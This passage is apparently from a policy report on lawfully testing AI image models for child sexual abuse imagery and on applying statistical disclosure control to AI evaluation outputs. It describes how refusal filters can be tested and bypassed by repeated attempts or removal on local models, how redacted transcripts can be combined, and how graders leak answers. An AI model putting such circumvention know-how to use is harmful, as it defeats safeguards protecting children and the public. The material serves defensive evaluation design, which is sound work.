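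Critics can sometimes make their case without seeing the hazardous text. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the 2022 paper too alarmist, and argued that making a new molecule is far harder than proposing one. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied in Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. Neither needed the list of 40,000 molecules to make her argument, but only someone who had it could have estimated how many of them a chemist could realistically make. That estimate would have helped to settle the disagreement.

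Confidential review partly solves this problem. The reviewers of the 2022 paper could see details of the method that the published version left out. A test facility could likewise have two outside experts regrade a sample of transcripts, under the same vetting and supervision as its own graders, and report how often they disagreed. Someone other than the developer should choose these experts, since a developer might prefer reviewers likely to agree with it.

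The facility also needs a fair way to handle experts it turns away. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that some researchers find the decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. They recommend guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. A test facility could adopt both, though it may not be able to reveal everything it learned about an applicant.

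Vetted reviewers will still be few, and they may share the assumptions of the people who designed the test. An expert who would have spotted a mistake may fail the vetting because of nationality or an unusual career. Admitting more reviewers reduces this problem but increases the risk of mishandling. In the earlier example, going from three readers to five raises that risk from about 1.5% to 2.5%. The increase is usually worth accepting when a developer will rely on the result to decide whether to release a model, because an undetected error could give millions of people access to a dangerous model.

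## Testing for illegal imagery within the law

A facility with vetted graders and a supervised room can lawfully study a procedure for growing a virus. Those precautions do not protect a tester who asks an image model for sexual abuse imagery of children, because the crime may be complete as soon as the model generates the image, regardless of how the file is then stored.

British law covers AI-made images as well as photographs. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, which is a computer-made image that looks like a photograph. Later Acts made it an offence to possess one, or to possess certain drawings and cartoons. The law applies whether the child in the picture is real, is based on a real child's likeness or does not exist, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

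AISI also describes creating or possessing this material as illegal in all contexts, which is slightly too strong. The law has defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, which regulates online services. Someone charged with possession can also try to prove a legitimate reason. A developer could argue that testing its product prevents crime, but it would have to do so in a criminal court, and few companies will want to be the first to try. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concludes that the law either blocks companies from testing or exposes them to significant legal risk.

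### The UK's scheme for authorised testers

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to testers whom the government has authorised. The defence can cover investigating whether someone built or adapted a system to produce prohibited material, and testing whether a system could produce it. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made any regulations. Until they do, a developer that generates an abuse image in a test has no more protection than it had before the Act.

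Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not have to approve each authorisation. The Home Office wants to be able to add testers and change their conditions quickly. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which runs the UK's hotline for reporting abuse imagery, as possible testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations.

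The Act leaves the detailed conditions to later regulations. The government will be able to charge for an authorisation, attach conditions to it, and suspend or withdraw it. The regulations may also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The Home Office wants this option for authorised testers who ignore safety rules. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, promises rigorous oversight and mandatory safeguards. AISI is helping to design the safeguards and says their aims include preventing leaks, limiting what a test may do and protecting researchers' wellbeing.

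This looks much like the accreditation an enclave gives its researchers, but the consequences of breaking the rules could be far worse. A researcher who breaks an enclave's rules usually loses access to data, whereas an authorised tester might also lose the defence, depending on how ministers write the regulations, and would then have committed a serious sexual offence.

The defence can extend beyond child abuse imagery to extreme pornography and to intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. It can also cover possessing a "paedophile manual", which matters for text models because one might write such a manual when a tester asks for advice. The list of offences omits some created by the same Act, including possession of pornographic images that appear to show sexual activity with someone under 16. That offence has its own defence for people with a legitimate reason, and ministers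 can add the offence to the list.

Another part of the Act, not yet in force in late August 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. Fine-tuning an image model to bring out its worst abilities, as evaluators do when they study other dangers, could be an offence even if the model never produced a picture. The testing defence can cover this offence too, but again only after ministers make the regulations.

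### The position in the United States

US federal law is narrower in one respect. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images that involved no real child and were not obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with rules on images indistinguishable from those of a real child, and on obscene images more generally. How far the Constitution protects wholly synthetic images is still disputed. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, argues that a US decision on such images could not stand in Britain. A facility with offices in both countries should therefore follow the stricter law, since sending a file between them could turn a disputed case into a clear offence.

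American testers have no federal protection, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Someone charged with possessing fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This might help a tester who got one illegal image by accident, but it is a poor basis for a test designed to find out whether a model will produce such images.

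The article proposes a safe harbour, a rule that would shield testers from liability if they met certain conditions. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues there that the law should encourage companies to make models used by tens of millions of people as safe as they can. Two bills in Congress would protect related work, but neither is designed to protect someone who has a model generate an image in a test. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would shield cloud companies that store abuse imagery under contract to police or prosecutors and meet security requirements. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) records that the bill moved from the Senate to the House in May 2026. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would create a voluntary framework for screening training data, with limited protection from liability, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*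 (2025).

### The EU ban on nudification systems

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make clothed people in photographs appear naked, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as the National Law Review explained in July 2026.

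The AI Act generally exempts testing done before a system reaches the market, so the ban probably does not apply to a developer's pre-release tests, but national criminal law still does. A 2011 EU directive requires member states to punish the production and possession of child abuse images, but gives them some choice about realistic pictures of children who do not exist. A tester may need to check the law both where the servers are and where the staff work.

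Nudification of adults is easier to test lawfully because adults, unlike children, can consent. In the UK, making a fake intimate image of an adult is an offence only if that person has not consented. A facility can ask volunteers for ordinary photographs of themselves, explain exactly what the system may do with them, and let the volunteers decide who sees the results and when they are deleted.

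### Tests that create no illegal image

AISI says most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". One is to check the training data against a hash list. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Police and hotlines calculate hashes for images they have confirmed as illegal and share only the codes, so a developer can search for those images without receiving copies. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so many lists also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

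These audits have found thousands of abuse images in two public datasets used to train image generators, LAION-5B and NudeNet, according to Thorn (2026), an American child-safety organisation that sells detection tools. In a study published in 2023, Stanford researchers identified the images in LAION-5B by matching hashes against those of known abuse images and having a Canadian child-protection centre confirm suspected ones, so they did not have to view the images themselves.

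If an audit finds nothing, the data contain no close match for any image on the list, but they may still contain abuse images that no hotline or police force has seen. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom's rules, finalised in November 2026, will require large platforms to look for such unseen material in public posts. A hash list alone can't detect it, so platforms need classifiers that identify what a picture shows, which make mistakes.

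Image models can combine things they have only seen separately, so training data free of illegal images do not guarantee a safe model. Partnership on AI (2024) describes this in a case study on models trained on both sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. Testers can assess the risk without asking for the illegal combination. They may be able to tell from the training records whether the model has seen both kinds of lawful image, and they can use harmless prompts to test how well it combines unrelated ideas. A model that has learned nothing about sexual content is unlikely to produce an illegal image without further training.

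If a model has learned both, testers should assume it can combine them, but they will not know how often it would do so, how realistic the result would be or whether the safeguards would stop it. The method is therefore better at clearing a model than at measuring how dangerous it is. The prompts also need to stay well away from the legal boundary, because a model can produce illegal content the tester did not ask for.

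Testers can also check the filter that refuses requests by disconnecting the image generator, sending the system written requests and recording which ones the filter would have passed on. This can show whether a new version blocks disguised requests that an old one accepted. Even a filter that blocks 99.5% of attempts may fail against a persistent user. If its errors are independent, someone who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through.

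A refusal test does not show what the model could draw without its filter, and an offender may be able to remove the filter from a model that runs on their own computer. In the UK, some requests are themselves illegal. For example, it is an offence to ask someone to create a fake intimate image of an adult without the adult's consent, although the testing defence can cover this offence. Lawyers should therefore review the list of requests before a test, even if the test cannot produce a picture.

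The most technical method is to examine the model's internal processing. Many image generators convert a request into numbers, then start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. A probe trained to recognise patterns in those numbers can estimate whether the model would produce prohibited content. It may catch a coded request that contains no suspicious words. But the developer has to train the probe on lawful examples, so its accuracy on illegal ones is uncertain. The probe also can't show whether the finished picture would have been realistic, or even recognisable.

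Testers have to stop image generation early, because British law treats data that a computer can convert into a photograph as a photograph. A nearly finished picture may therefore be illegal even if nobody has displayed it. The safest approach is to have the probe read only the numbers that represent the request, and to end the run before the model removes any noise. The probe then has less information, so it will probably make more mistakes.

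### How an authorised tester could handle images

If the UK government authorises direct tests, the testers can learn from organisations that already handle this material. IWF analysts assess suspected images, and the charity supplies hashes to technology companies. British police forces share a Child Abuse Image Database, so an officer does not have to grade an image that another force has already graded. US criminal courts have a rule similar to an enclave's. Abuse images stay under the control of the government or the court, and a defendant's expert has to examine them at a government facility.

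An authorised tester would need a locked room used only for this work, and a closed network that lets model files in but no images out. The general rules on vetting and phones that apply to pathogen protocols apply here too. The tester should keep a list of every analyst's name that the government can inspect. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the illegal image will exist there first, so the developer would need authorisation as well. It is simpler to bring the model's files into the room.

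A classifier can check each image as the model produces it and stop the run if one appears illegal. An analyst then confirms the result, starting with a small, blurred, black-and-white version and looking more closely only if necessary. The facility records the result and immediately deletes the image, along with any copies in temporary files and backups.

Deleting the picture may not be enough. An image generator usually starts from a random number called a seed, and the same model, request, settings and seed will often produce the same picture again, so keeping a log of all four is nearly equivalent to keeping the picture. The facility should delete the seed too, and protect any request that produced illegal imagery, because an offender could reuse it. It can safely keep a hash of the picture and use it to show that a copy found online came from the test.

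An image may show a real child, which is one reason not to delete it immediately. Models sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, and the police may be able to identify the victim. In such cases, the facility should transfer the image to the police or a hotline by a route agreed in advance, and tell the developer that its training data may contain illegal material.

US online services that discover apparent child abuse imagery must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. If test images arrived without a label, investigators could spend days looking for a child who does not exist. A test facility should ask the center beforehand which images it wants, and label every image it sends as the product of a test.

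The staff need protection from the material too. The Internet Watch Foundation uses a false name for one of its analysts in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) because it protects all their identities. It also requires them to have regular counselling. An authorised tester could add short shifts and let staff stop at once without giving a reason. Support should continue after people leave, since the effects may appear later.

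Limiting access to a few people, as with pathogen protocols, works less well for illegal imagery because each analyst then has to view more of it. It is better to reduce the number of images people have to view than to add analysts or overwork a few, which is another reason to have software do most of the sorting.

### Whether testers should have an exemption

The Home Office's main argument is that developers who can't test a model directly don't know when its safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. The law that prevents this testing doesn't stop offenders. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Some of the people making these videos now probably know more than the developers about what certain models can produce.

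Testing may create new abuse material, but the amount can be very small if testers stop at the first illegal image. To show with 95% confidence that a model produces illegal images in fewer than 1% of attempts, testers need 299 attempts with no illegal result. Each test should therefore create at most one illegal image, when a model fails. The total could be higher if the classifier misses some images, and because the model must be tested again after each repair.

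Even a test that generates only one image may harm someone. If the model reproduces a real child's face from its training data, that child becomes the subject of an abuse image without knowing it. The best response to this objection is to use direct tests only when indirect methods can't settle a decision. For example, if an audit finds known abuse images in the training data, the developer already has enough reason to remove them and retrain the model, without generating any images first.

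The exemption could also attract people who want access to the material. Vetting will not catch all of them, so the room should make misuse difficult by having two people present, using software that hides most images, and preventing testers from choosing requests freely. Someone caught with abuse images could also claim to have been testing a model. The UK scheme deals with this fairly well because testers need authorisation before they begin. A safe harbour that protected anyone acting in good faith would be easier to exploit, since a court would have to work out a person's motives afterwards.

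AISI acknowledges that pre-release tests can't fully prevent misuse, especially of models that people can download and retrain. Testing is also voluntary, so the developers who care least may never apply. The IWF wants the government to require companies to evaluate models before release. It has an interest in the scheme because it is likely to be an authorised tester, but it also has unusually long experience of handling such images. When an MP asked about compulsory testing, technology minister Narayan ruled nothing out but made no commitment in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

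A narrow exemption still seems worth having, partly because it could improve the tests that everyone else uses. Nobody can easily check whether a probe or a refusal test correctly predicts what images a model would produce. An authorised tester could run the direct and indirect tests on the same few models and publish how often the results agreed, without releasing any images or requests. Developers could then rely on the indirect tests that proved accurate. Until then, a developer whose model has learned both ingredients should assume it can produce illegal images and add safeguards.

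## How statistical disclosure control measures the risk in a result

Statistical offices apply the numerical checks of statistical disclosure control to results before releasing them, because a table that looks harmless can reveal facts about a particular person. A table of AI test results can look just as harmless. For example, one showing how often two tests of image models agreed would contain no images or requests. A facility that tests AI can use several of the offices' checks on its scores, but they work less well on transcripts and models.

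### Small counts

In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues give the example of a table that shows one death from a new Covid variant among female accountants in Cornwall. The table doesn't name the woman, but people who knew her could recognise her and learn how she died.

The usual protection is a minimum count for every cell in a table. A count of two is still risky, because each of the two people can subtract themselves and learn about the other. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, explains that three is the only minimum with a clear statistical justification, which assumes that the people in the cell don't share what they know. Most organisations use five or ten to leave a margin for error. Ritchie's guide includes a similar table of graduates.

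| Education | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

With a minimum of 10, the office must remove the 8 and the 4, which is called suppression. That isn't enough here, because anyone can subtract 21 from 29 and recover the 8. The office can leave out the affected totals or recalculate them. If it wants to keep the true totals, it must also hide the 21 and the 18, which is called secondary suppression. A reader can then work out that the two missing numbers for women add up to 12, but not what each one is.

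Secondary suppression hides two harmless numbers to protect two risky ones, and researchers dislike it. A simpler remedy is to merge the college and vocational rows into one, with 39 men and 12 women. The table loses some detail, but every number in it is accurate and above the minimum.

Large counts can also reveal information about individuals. If all 200 students in a survey had used cannabis, anyone who knows that a student took part learns that the student has used it. This is called class disclosure. An empty cell can cause it too, such as one showing that nobody in a village earns more than £45,000. Checkers can ignore a zero that everyone would expect, such as the number of patients over 80 with a living parent.

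### Totals that one firm dominates

A total of many firms' sales can still reveal the sales of one firm. Ritchie gives an example with 20 values, which could be the sales of 20 firms in thousands of pounds.

| Firms | Sales |
|---|---|
| Largest | 2,301 |
| Second-largest | 624 |
| Other 18 together | 300 |
| Published total | 3,225 |

The second-largest firm can subtract its own sales from the total and conclude that the largest firm sold at most 2,601, which is 13% above the true figure. The p% rule blocks a total if this margin is too small. To calculate the margin, a checker adds up the sales of all but the two largest firms and divides by the sales of the largest, which here gives 300 ÷ 2,301, or 13.0%. If the office requires a margin above 10%, it can publish the total.

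Another test, the N-K rule, blocks a total if the *N* largest firms account for *K*% of it or more. With *N* at 2 and *K* at 90, this total fails because the top two firms account for 90.7%. The two rules disagree because the p% rule measures how closely a competitor could estimate one firm's sales, while the N-K rule measures how much of the total comes from a few firms. Ritchie thinks dominance rarely matters in practice. For example, BP and Shell might dominate the turnover of the UK oil industry, but they probably know more about each other than they could learn from a published total.

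### Differencing

Two results can each pass these tests but together reveal information about a person. In another of Ritchie's examples, a researcher calculates average earnings in a village of 16 people, then recalculates it after leaving out the highest earner as unrepresentative.

| Release | People | Average | Average × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole village | 16 | £49,125 | £786,000 |
| Without the highest earner | 15 | £32,400 | £486,000 |
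| Difference | 1 | | £300,000 |

Both averages cover more than 10 people, but subtracting one total from the other, which is called differencing, shows that the person included in only one of them earned £300,000.

Releases from different organisations can also reveal a person's data when combined. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of Marcia, whose record appears in a dataset of state employees and another of a company's clients. In each, she is one of four people with the same age band and postal area, so both datasets meet the *k*-anonymity standard with *k* = 4. The credit scores in her group are 590, 597, 613 and 650 in the first dataset and 376, 613, 727 and 815 in the second. Only 613 appears in both, so it must be hers. Neither organisation could have found this risk by checking only its own data.

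Ritchie finds very little evidence about how often differencing happens in research, and suspects that it is mainly a problem within a single project, because separate projects prepare their data differently. A higher minimum count reduces the risk, since two large groups are less likely to differ by exactly one person. The checking software that Preen and colleagues describe does not yet test for differencing across tables, partly because it assesses each result as the researcher produces it.

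### Rounding and noise

Rounding makes exact subtraction impossible. If the office rounds the graduate table to the nearest 5, the numbers of women become 105, 10 and 5, which add up to 120, but the rounded total is 115. A determined reader can sometimes use such mismatches to work out the true numbers. Rounding also distorts small numbers the most, changing the 4 by 25% and the 212 by less than 1%.

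Rounding gives little protection to someone with unusually high earnings. If the researcher rounded the two village averages to the nearest £1,000, a reader could still work out that the missing person earned between £288,500 and £319,500.

An office can instead add a small random amount, called noise, to each number. This works well in a printed table. But if a website generates new noise for each request, a user could request the same table 100 times and average the answers to estimate the true numbers. To prevent this, some offices always add the same noise to numbers about the same group of people.

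### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result may depend on any one person's record. Fioretto and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

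Here exp(ε) means 2.718 raised to the power ε. Adding or removing one person can therefore multiply the chance of any result by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance, δ. An ε of 1 allows the chance to change by a factor of up to 2.7, and an ε of 5 by a factor of up to 148. If ε and δ are both zero, the result doesn't depend on the data, so privacy is perfect but the result is useless. Organisations normally set δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

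A survey method from 1965 illustrates what ε means. The researcher asks whether people have an embarrassing trait, and each person tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. Anyone who gets heads tosses again, then says yes for heads and no for tails. People with the trait say yes 75% of the time, and people without it say yes 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio, is about 1.1. A single yes is only weak evidence that the person has the trait, but the researcher can still estimate the total. If 400 people out of 1,000 say yes, about 300 have the trait, because 75% of 300 plus 25% of 700 is 400.

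An office can add noise with an average size of 1/ε to a count before publishing it. An ε of 0.5 gives an average error of 2, which hardly affects a count of 212 but could double a count of 2.

The losses add up over repeated releases. If one release has an ε of 0.5 and another 0.3, the two together have an ε of 0.8, because the probability ratios multiply and exp(0.5) × exp(0.3) = exp(0.8). Ten releases at 0.5 reach a total of 5. An organisation can therefore set a limit in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop releasing results when the total reaches that limit. The addition rule extends the guarantee to any number of queries if someone tracks the total, whereas Ritchie's guide warns that the guarantee holds only for single queries.

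Adding the ε values of separate releases often overstates the total privacy loss. *Tabular Data Synthesis with Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a tighter formula. Under it, 100 releases at an ε of 0.1 each total about 5.9 instead of 10, if the organisation accepts a δ of one in 100,000.

Nobody has settled what ε should be. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy a relatively mature technology that lacks standards. According to *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), the definition of differential privacy gives ε no concrete practical meaning, and most guidance only lists values that others have used.

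The guarantee also has a deliberate limit. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a smoker who joins a study in the early 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer raises his premiums. Under differential privacy, this isn't a breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him.

### Trained models as outputs

Statistical checkers consider regression results very safe. Each coefficient depends on everyone in the data, so a reader can't separate out one person. A trained machine-learning model also consists largely of numbers calculated from many records, but Ritchie and colleagues explain that enclaves treat its release as a special risk because it may have millions of parameters, far too many for a person to check, and because some types of model store training records outright.

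An attacker can also use a model to learn about its training data. In a membership attack, they test whether a known person's record was in the data, which could reveal, for example, that the person was a patient at a particular clinic. In model inversion, they try to reconstruct the records. One such attack produced an imperfect copy of a training image. Ritchie and colleagues point out that people are good at recognising faces from imperfect copies, and that enclaves have no guidelines on how close a copy must be to count as disclosure.

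Language models can repeat their training text word for word. Fioretto and colleagues describe a chatbot that the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained on private messages. The company had tried to remove personal details, but the chatbot still repeated parts of people's conversations to its users.

Enclaves can attack a model themselves before they release it. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents free software for this. One test removes a value from a person's record and checks whether the model's confidence singles out the correct value. If the test succeeds more often for people in the training data than for others, the model is leaking information about them. The software also estimates the worst case, because an enclave can't control which attacks people invent later. It does this by giving the simulated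 attacker more information than a real one would probably have.

Some data owners have simply restricted release. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told researchers not to share generative models trained on its controlled genetic data with anyone who lacked approval to use the data, and not to keep the models after a project ended, according to its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. NIH later described this as a temporary pause and asked for public comments.

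Developers can also train a model with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion parameters and an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers took about a million samples of its training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no copying, although every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had copied some text. However, the protection made the model less capable. It scored 11% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for an ordinary model of similar size.

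In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi later found copying when they tested passages that appear at least five times in a large public dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with twice as many parameters. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. If five sequences contain the same passage, their combined ε can reach 10, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 22,000.

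Searching only for exact copies of training text would miss most of the copying. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that approximate copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones.

### Two redacted copies of one transcript

Differencing also applies to AI evaluations, except that someone with two redacted transcripts usually combines them instead of subtracting one from the other. Suppose a model has written a six-part procedure for growing a dangerous virus, and the facility redacts one copy for policy researchers and another for laboratory safety specialists. Each copy lacks two essential parts, so a checker who sees only one would reasonably approve it.

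| Part | Policy copy | Laboratory copy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| 2 | Removed | Shown | Shown |
| 3 | Shown | Removed | Shown |
| 4 | Removed | Shown | Shown |
| 5 | Shown | Removed | Shown |
| 6 | Shown | Shown | Shown |

If two copies of a procedure omit different parts, anyone with both has the whole procedure. The facility can prevent this by removing the same essential parts from every copy. It also has to compare each new copy with all earlier releases together, not just one at a time, because three copies that each show a different third of the procedure reveal all of it only when combined.

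Secondary suppression is useful here too. If the facility removes a setting from part 4, an expert may still be able to work it out from an error message in part 5 or a grader's comment, so the facility has to remove those as well.

Rounding and noise work for scores but not for procedures. A facility can report that a model solved about 60% of its tasks without misleading anyone. If the facility randomly altered the quantities in a procedure, reviewers could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake, and an expert might still be able to correct the altered numbers.

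Scores are vulnerable to ordinary differencing. If a facility reports that a model solved 12 of 40 tasks, then adds a publicly described task and reports 13 of 41, readers learn that the model solved the new task. A perfect score, such as 50 out of 50, is a class disclosure because it reveals the result of every task. This matters when the tasks are public and an attacker would learn something new from the model's success at one of them. Reporting scores in broad bands, such as "over 80%", avoids both problems.

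### Tuned models and automatic graders

A model that a facility has fine-tuned on hazardous text may repeat that text, just as Scatter Lab's chatbot repeated private messages. The facility can test for this on site by giving the model the beginning of each hazardous training document and checking whether it continues with the rest. The test should count both exact copies and close paraphrases, because a reworded protocol works just as well. A model that passes may still be dangerous, since it could have learned to write new protocols without memorising any from its training documents.

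Automatic graders are a less obvious risk. A facility might train one on hundreds of answers to the same few questions. The correct steps would then appear many times in the training data, and differential privacy protects repeated text least.

A grader can also reveal the right answer without repeating any text. Suppose a protocol has 14 elements with three plausible options for each, which gives almost 4.8 million combinations. If the grader marks each element separately, someone can find the correct combination in at most three attempts by changing all the elements at once. The facility can reduce what the grader reveals by giving only a single overall mark or limiting the number of attempts. It should therefore protect a grader at least as carefully as the rubric behind it.

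### Where the formulas fail

Minimum counts measure how hard it is to identify a person in a group, which has little to do with whether text is dangerous. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, only about four people with AI models and five without them completed the core sequence. A strict minimum of 10 would block the release of both numbers, although neither would help anyone grow a virus. The rule could still protect the participants' privacy, but it would not help a reviewer judge whether an exploit is dangerous.

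The dominance rules are slightly more useful. If one task contributes most of an overall score, the score nearly reveals how the model did on that task. But the rules apply only to totals, so they don't cover an exploit or a protocol.

Differential privacy fails for a more basic reason. It protects each record's contribution but doesn't keep a fact secret. In announcing Google's differentially private model VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appeared in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. A method for growing a virus works whichever transcript the facility leaves out, just as the link between smoking and cancer holds whichever person a study leaves out.

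Differential privacy is also poorly suited to text in which only a few passages are sensitive. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) points out that the technique protects every sentence equally, which can make a model less useful than necessary. A facility could still use differential privacy to protect the people in an uplift study, or a company secret that appears in a single transcript.

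### What a measure of hazard would have to estimate

Evaluators appear to have no agreed measure of hazard comparable to a cell count. In principle, the hazard of a release is the harm people could do with it minus the harm they could do without it. For one potential attacker, this is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

where *p*₁ is the chance that the attacker succeeds with the released file, *p*₀ is the chance without it, and *H* is the harm that success would cause. Adding this up over everyone who might try gives the total.

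Like differential privacy, the formula compares two situations that differ in one respect. An office that uses differential privacy can calculate its probabilities because it chose the noise. Nobody knows the probabilities for attackers, and measuring them takes large experiments. Even the trial with 153 novices was too small to give a precise answer, and a facility can't run a trial for every file.

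A practical measure would have to account for whether the material works and how much of the whole a reader would have after combining it with public sources and earlier releases. It would also have to account for the reader's skill, because an expert may need only ten minutes to fill in a missing step that stops a novice. Time also matters, because an exploit loses value as people update their software, while a protocol for growing a virus may work for decades.

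The simplest candidate measure is the number of rubric elements that a file contains. It is easy to compute and much like a cell count, but it gives easy and difficult steps equal weight. A file with 13 of 14 elements could be fairly safe if it lacks the step that defeats most laboratories, and a file with only that step could be dangerous. Experts could weight the elements by difficulty, though they may disagree about the weights.

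Another possible measure of risk is how much work an attacker would still have to do to restore the redacted text. To estimate this, the facility could give a vetted expert the redacted file and all its earlier releases, then time how long the expert takes to restore what is missing. This test resembles the simulated attacks that enclaves run on trained models, and it would have caught the problem with the two redacted copies. However, it is slow and produces a new copy of the dangerous text. The expert may also know more or less than a real attacker. Similarly, Ritchie considers statistical models of re-identification generally meaningless because they can't model what an attacker already knows.

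The risk from exploits may be the easiest to measure. A facility can test an exploit in a sealed range against common versions of the target software, then estimate how many computers still run a vulnerable version. It can update the estimate as people install the fix. But the estimate doesn't account for what those computers do, and a hospital's systems matter more than the same number of old laptops.

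Ritchie acknowledges that statistical offices have no agreed way to decide what makes a result disclosive, and that their choice of minimum count is arbitrary. But checkers who count the people in a cell will get the same number, while virologists may disagree about how dangerous a redacted protocol is. A facility could begin by having several experts independently rate the same sample of files, then set release limits only on measures where their ratings mostly agree.

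## How output checking works in practice

A minimum count helps a checker see which cells in a table look risky, but someone still has to decide whether the table may leave the enclave. Enclaves differ in how much they check. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, found that enclaves in France, Germany and the UK checked every result. Those in Denmark checked everything from inexperienced researchers and a random sample of everyone else's work. Those in Sweden and at the European Central Bank checked nothing and trusted researchers to follow written guidance.

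### One release request

OpenSAFELY, a platform at the University of Oxford, lets researchers analyse private health records without opening the records themselves. Suppose a researcher wants to show a table of hospital admissions by age to a colleague outside the secure environment. The researcher first checks the table for small counts using Airlock, viewing software inside the environment. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), the researcher then fills in a form explaining what each file shows and what they have done to protect patients. Every user must complete training in this process before starting work.

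Two checkers who have passed an exam review the files independently. They can't open the raw data, so they depend on the form submitted with the files and on the counts behind each figure. A graph of average blood pressure, for example, must come with the number of patients behind each average. Under OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, researchers remove any count of seven or below and round the rest. They must round before calculating percentages, because a percentage calculated from the true count may reveal that count.

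Each of the two checkers can approve a file, approve it subject to a change, or reject it because the platform doesn't release that type of file. If a change is necessary, the checker explains it and the researcher resubmits the file. Once both checkers approve, the files move to a server outside the secure environment.

Many rejections have little to do with privacy. OpenSAFELY attributes about 25% of them to missing context, 10% to missing underlying data and 10% to file types it doesn't accept. If each rejected file had one main fault, checkers rejected nearly half without finding a risky number. Most of the others had unrounded or small counts.

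*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) advises on how checkers and researchers should negotiate, drawing partly on a meeting of staff from 15 organisations. It suggests telephoning a researcher about a doubtful result, since a short call often settles what would take many emails. A checker may approve part of a request but should not have to edit the file, or researchers will start using checkers as editors. The guide also advises against checking whether the research is good, or routinely checking whether it stays within the approved project. It reports evidence of only two results outside a project's scope, both on obviously different subjects.

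Sometimes the organisation that supplied the data also wants to approve the results. Green and colleagues recommend treating the supplier's view as advice where possible, because few people outside enclaves have training in disclosure and the supplier is likely to be more cautious. The enclave then records its decision. SATRE's *Output Management*, part of a specification for enclaves, calls for a record of what left the enclave, when, and who authorised it. OpenSAFELY also keeps the checkers' requests for changes and the researchers' replies, according to the Bennett Institute (2025).

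### Fixed rules and rules of thumb

A rules-based enclave releases every result that meets fixed rules and refuses the rest. A principles-based enclave starts from similar rules, but a checker may release a result that breaks them or block one that meets them.

Fixed rules are quick to apply and lead to the same decision for every researcher. Staff need little statistical training to use them, and the checking can be fully automated. In *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, Alves and Ritchie describe an online service at Statistics Norway where software makes every decision and researchers see it immediately. To make this safe, the service sets very strict limits, including an initial minimum of 1,000 observations for tables. Fixed rules also reassure the organisations that supply data, because these organisations usually know the rules from official statistics.

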